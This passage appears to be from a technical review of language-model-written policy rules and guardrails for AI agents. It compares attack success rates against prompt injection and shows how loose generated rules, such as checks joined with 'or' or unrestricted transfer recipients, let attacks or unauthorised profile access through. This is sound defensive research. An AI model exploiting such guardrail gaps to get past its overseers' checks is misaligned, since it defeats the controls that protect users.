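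Equal scores don't prove that the two specifications are equivalent. Kamath and colleagues print both versions of the rule for opening a customer's profile and consider both correct, but note that the model added unnecessary checks. The handwritten rule lets the agent open only the profile of the customer it has identified. The model's printed clause requires a successful identification by email but then accepts any user ID. Unless another rule prevents it, a customer could identify themselves honestly and then have the agent open someone else's profile. Ordinary customers rarely try this, so a test on ordinary tasks would probably miss the problem.

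The unnecessary checks also contain a logical error. They require the agent to open the profile before it cancels an order, before it changes an address, and so on, with one condition for each of six tools, but the model joined the conditions with "or". Each condition is automatically true if the agent never uses that tool. The whole group therefore fails only if the agent uses all six tools without opening a profile first, so in practice these checks restrict nothing.

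Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules for household robots. Of the actions these rules flagged as hazardous, 95.56 percent were hazardous, but the rules caught only 70.96 percent of the hazards. Rules written by o1 also identified 87.26 percent of risky code and kept self-driving cars within the law in 5 of 8 scenarios. Handwritten rules prevented the violations in all the driving scenarios.

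Cardei and colleagues had three newer models write a policy for each task, without human revision. Writing a policy took 5 to 9 seconds on average and cost at most about 4 cents. With DiffusionGemma, these policies stopped every adaptive attack on Slack, Workspace and Travel, but not every one on Banking.

| Author of the banking policies | Attacks succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
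| Language model, revised by people | 0% | 44.44% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.03% | 50.69% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.81% | 54.86% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.50% | 52.08% |

The unrevised policies were looser, so the agent completed more tasks but more attacks succeeded. One cause may be that CoDA takes the permitted recipients of bank transfers from the user's request. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill and the account number appears only in the bill, CoDA leaves the recipient unrestricted. All three sets of policies let through more banking attacks than the prompt-based guardrail, which allowed 6.25 percent. A flawed policy can therefore be less safe, even when strictly enforced, than a good description enforced through prompting.

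Examples of real use can expose errors that documentation does not. Cheang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write grammars for three query languages from documentation and from records of queries that had worked or failed. On Amazon's language, the faster version of their agent had 98.9 percent precision, which they prioritised because a grammar should not block correct queries. Precision fell to 11.3 percent without the records but was still 98.8 percent without the documentation. Even with both sources, recall was only 17.6 percent for the faster version and 55.5 percent for the version with no time limit. For a company policy, the equivalent of these records would be past conversations in which people have marked each violation.

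A solver can find some mistakes before any test is run. *MANTRA* (2026), which generates tests of whether agents comply with policies, compares the compliance checks with a formal model of what the tools can do. For example, a check might require an agent to look at the inventory before it assigns a warehouse worker to an order. If the checks and the model conflict, the Z3 solver returns a short sequence of calls that shows the conflict, so the developer can see which is wrong.

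This method finds contradictions, but a forgotten rule contradicts nothing, so people still have to compare the specification with the policy. Preparing *Soteria* (2026), a newer guardrail tested on an updated version of τ-bench, took a few hours per benchmark, mostly for reading the policy and checking generated output. A rule that is too loose is harder to notice afterwards than one that is too strict, because it doesn't cause the failed tasks and complaints that a strict rule does, and a conformance score based on the same rules stays at 100 percent. To detect a loose rule, a developer needs test cases labelled by people who have read the policy but not the specification.
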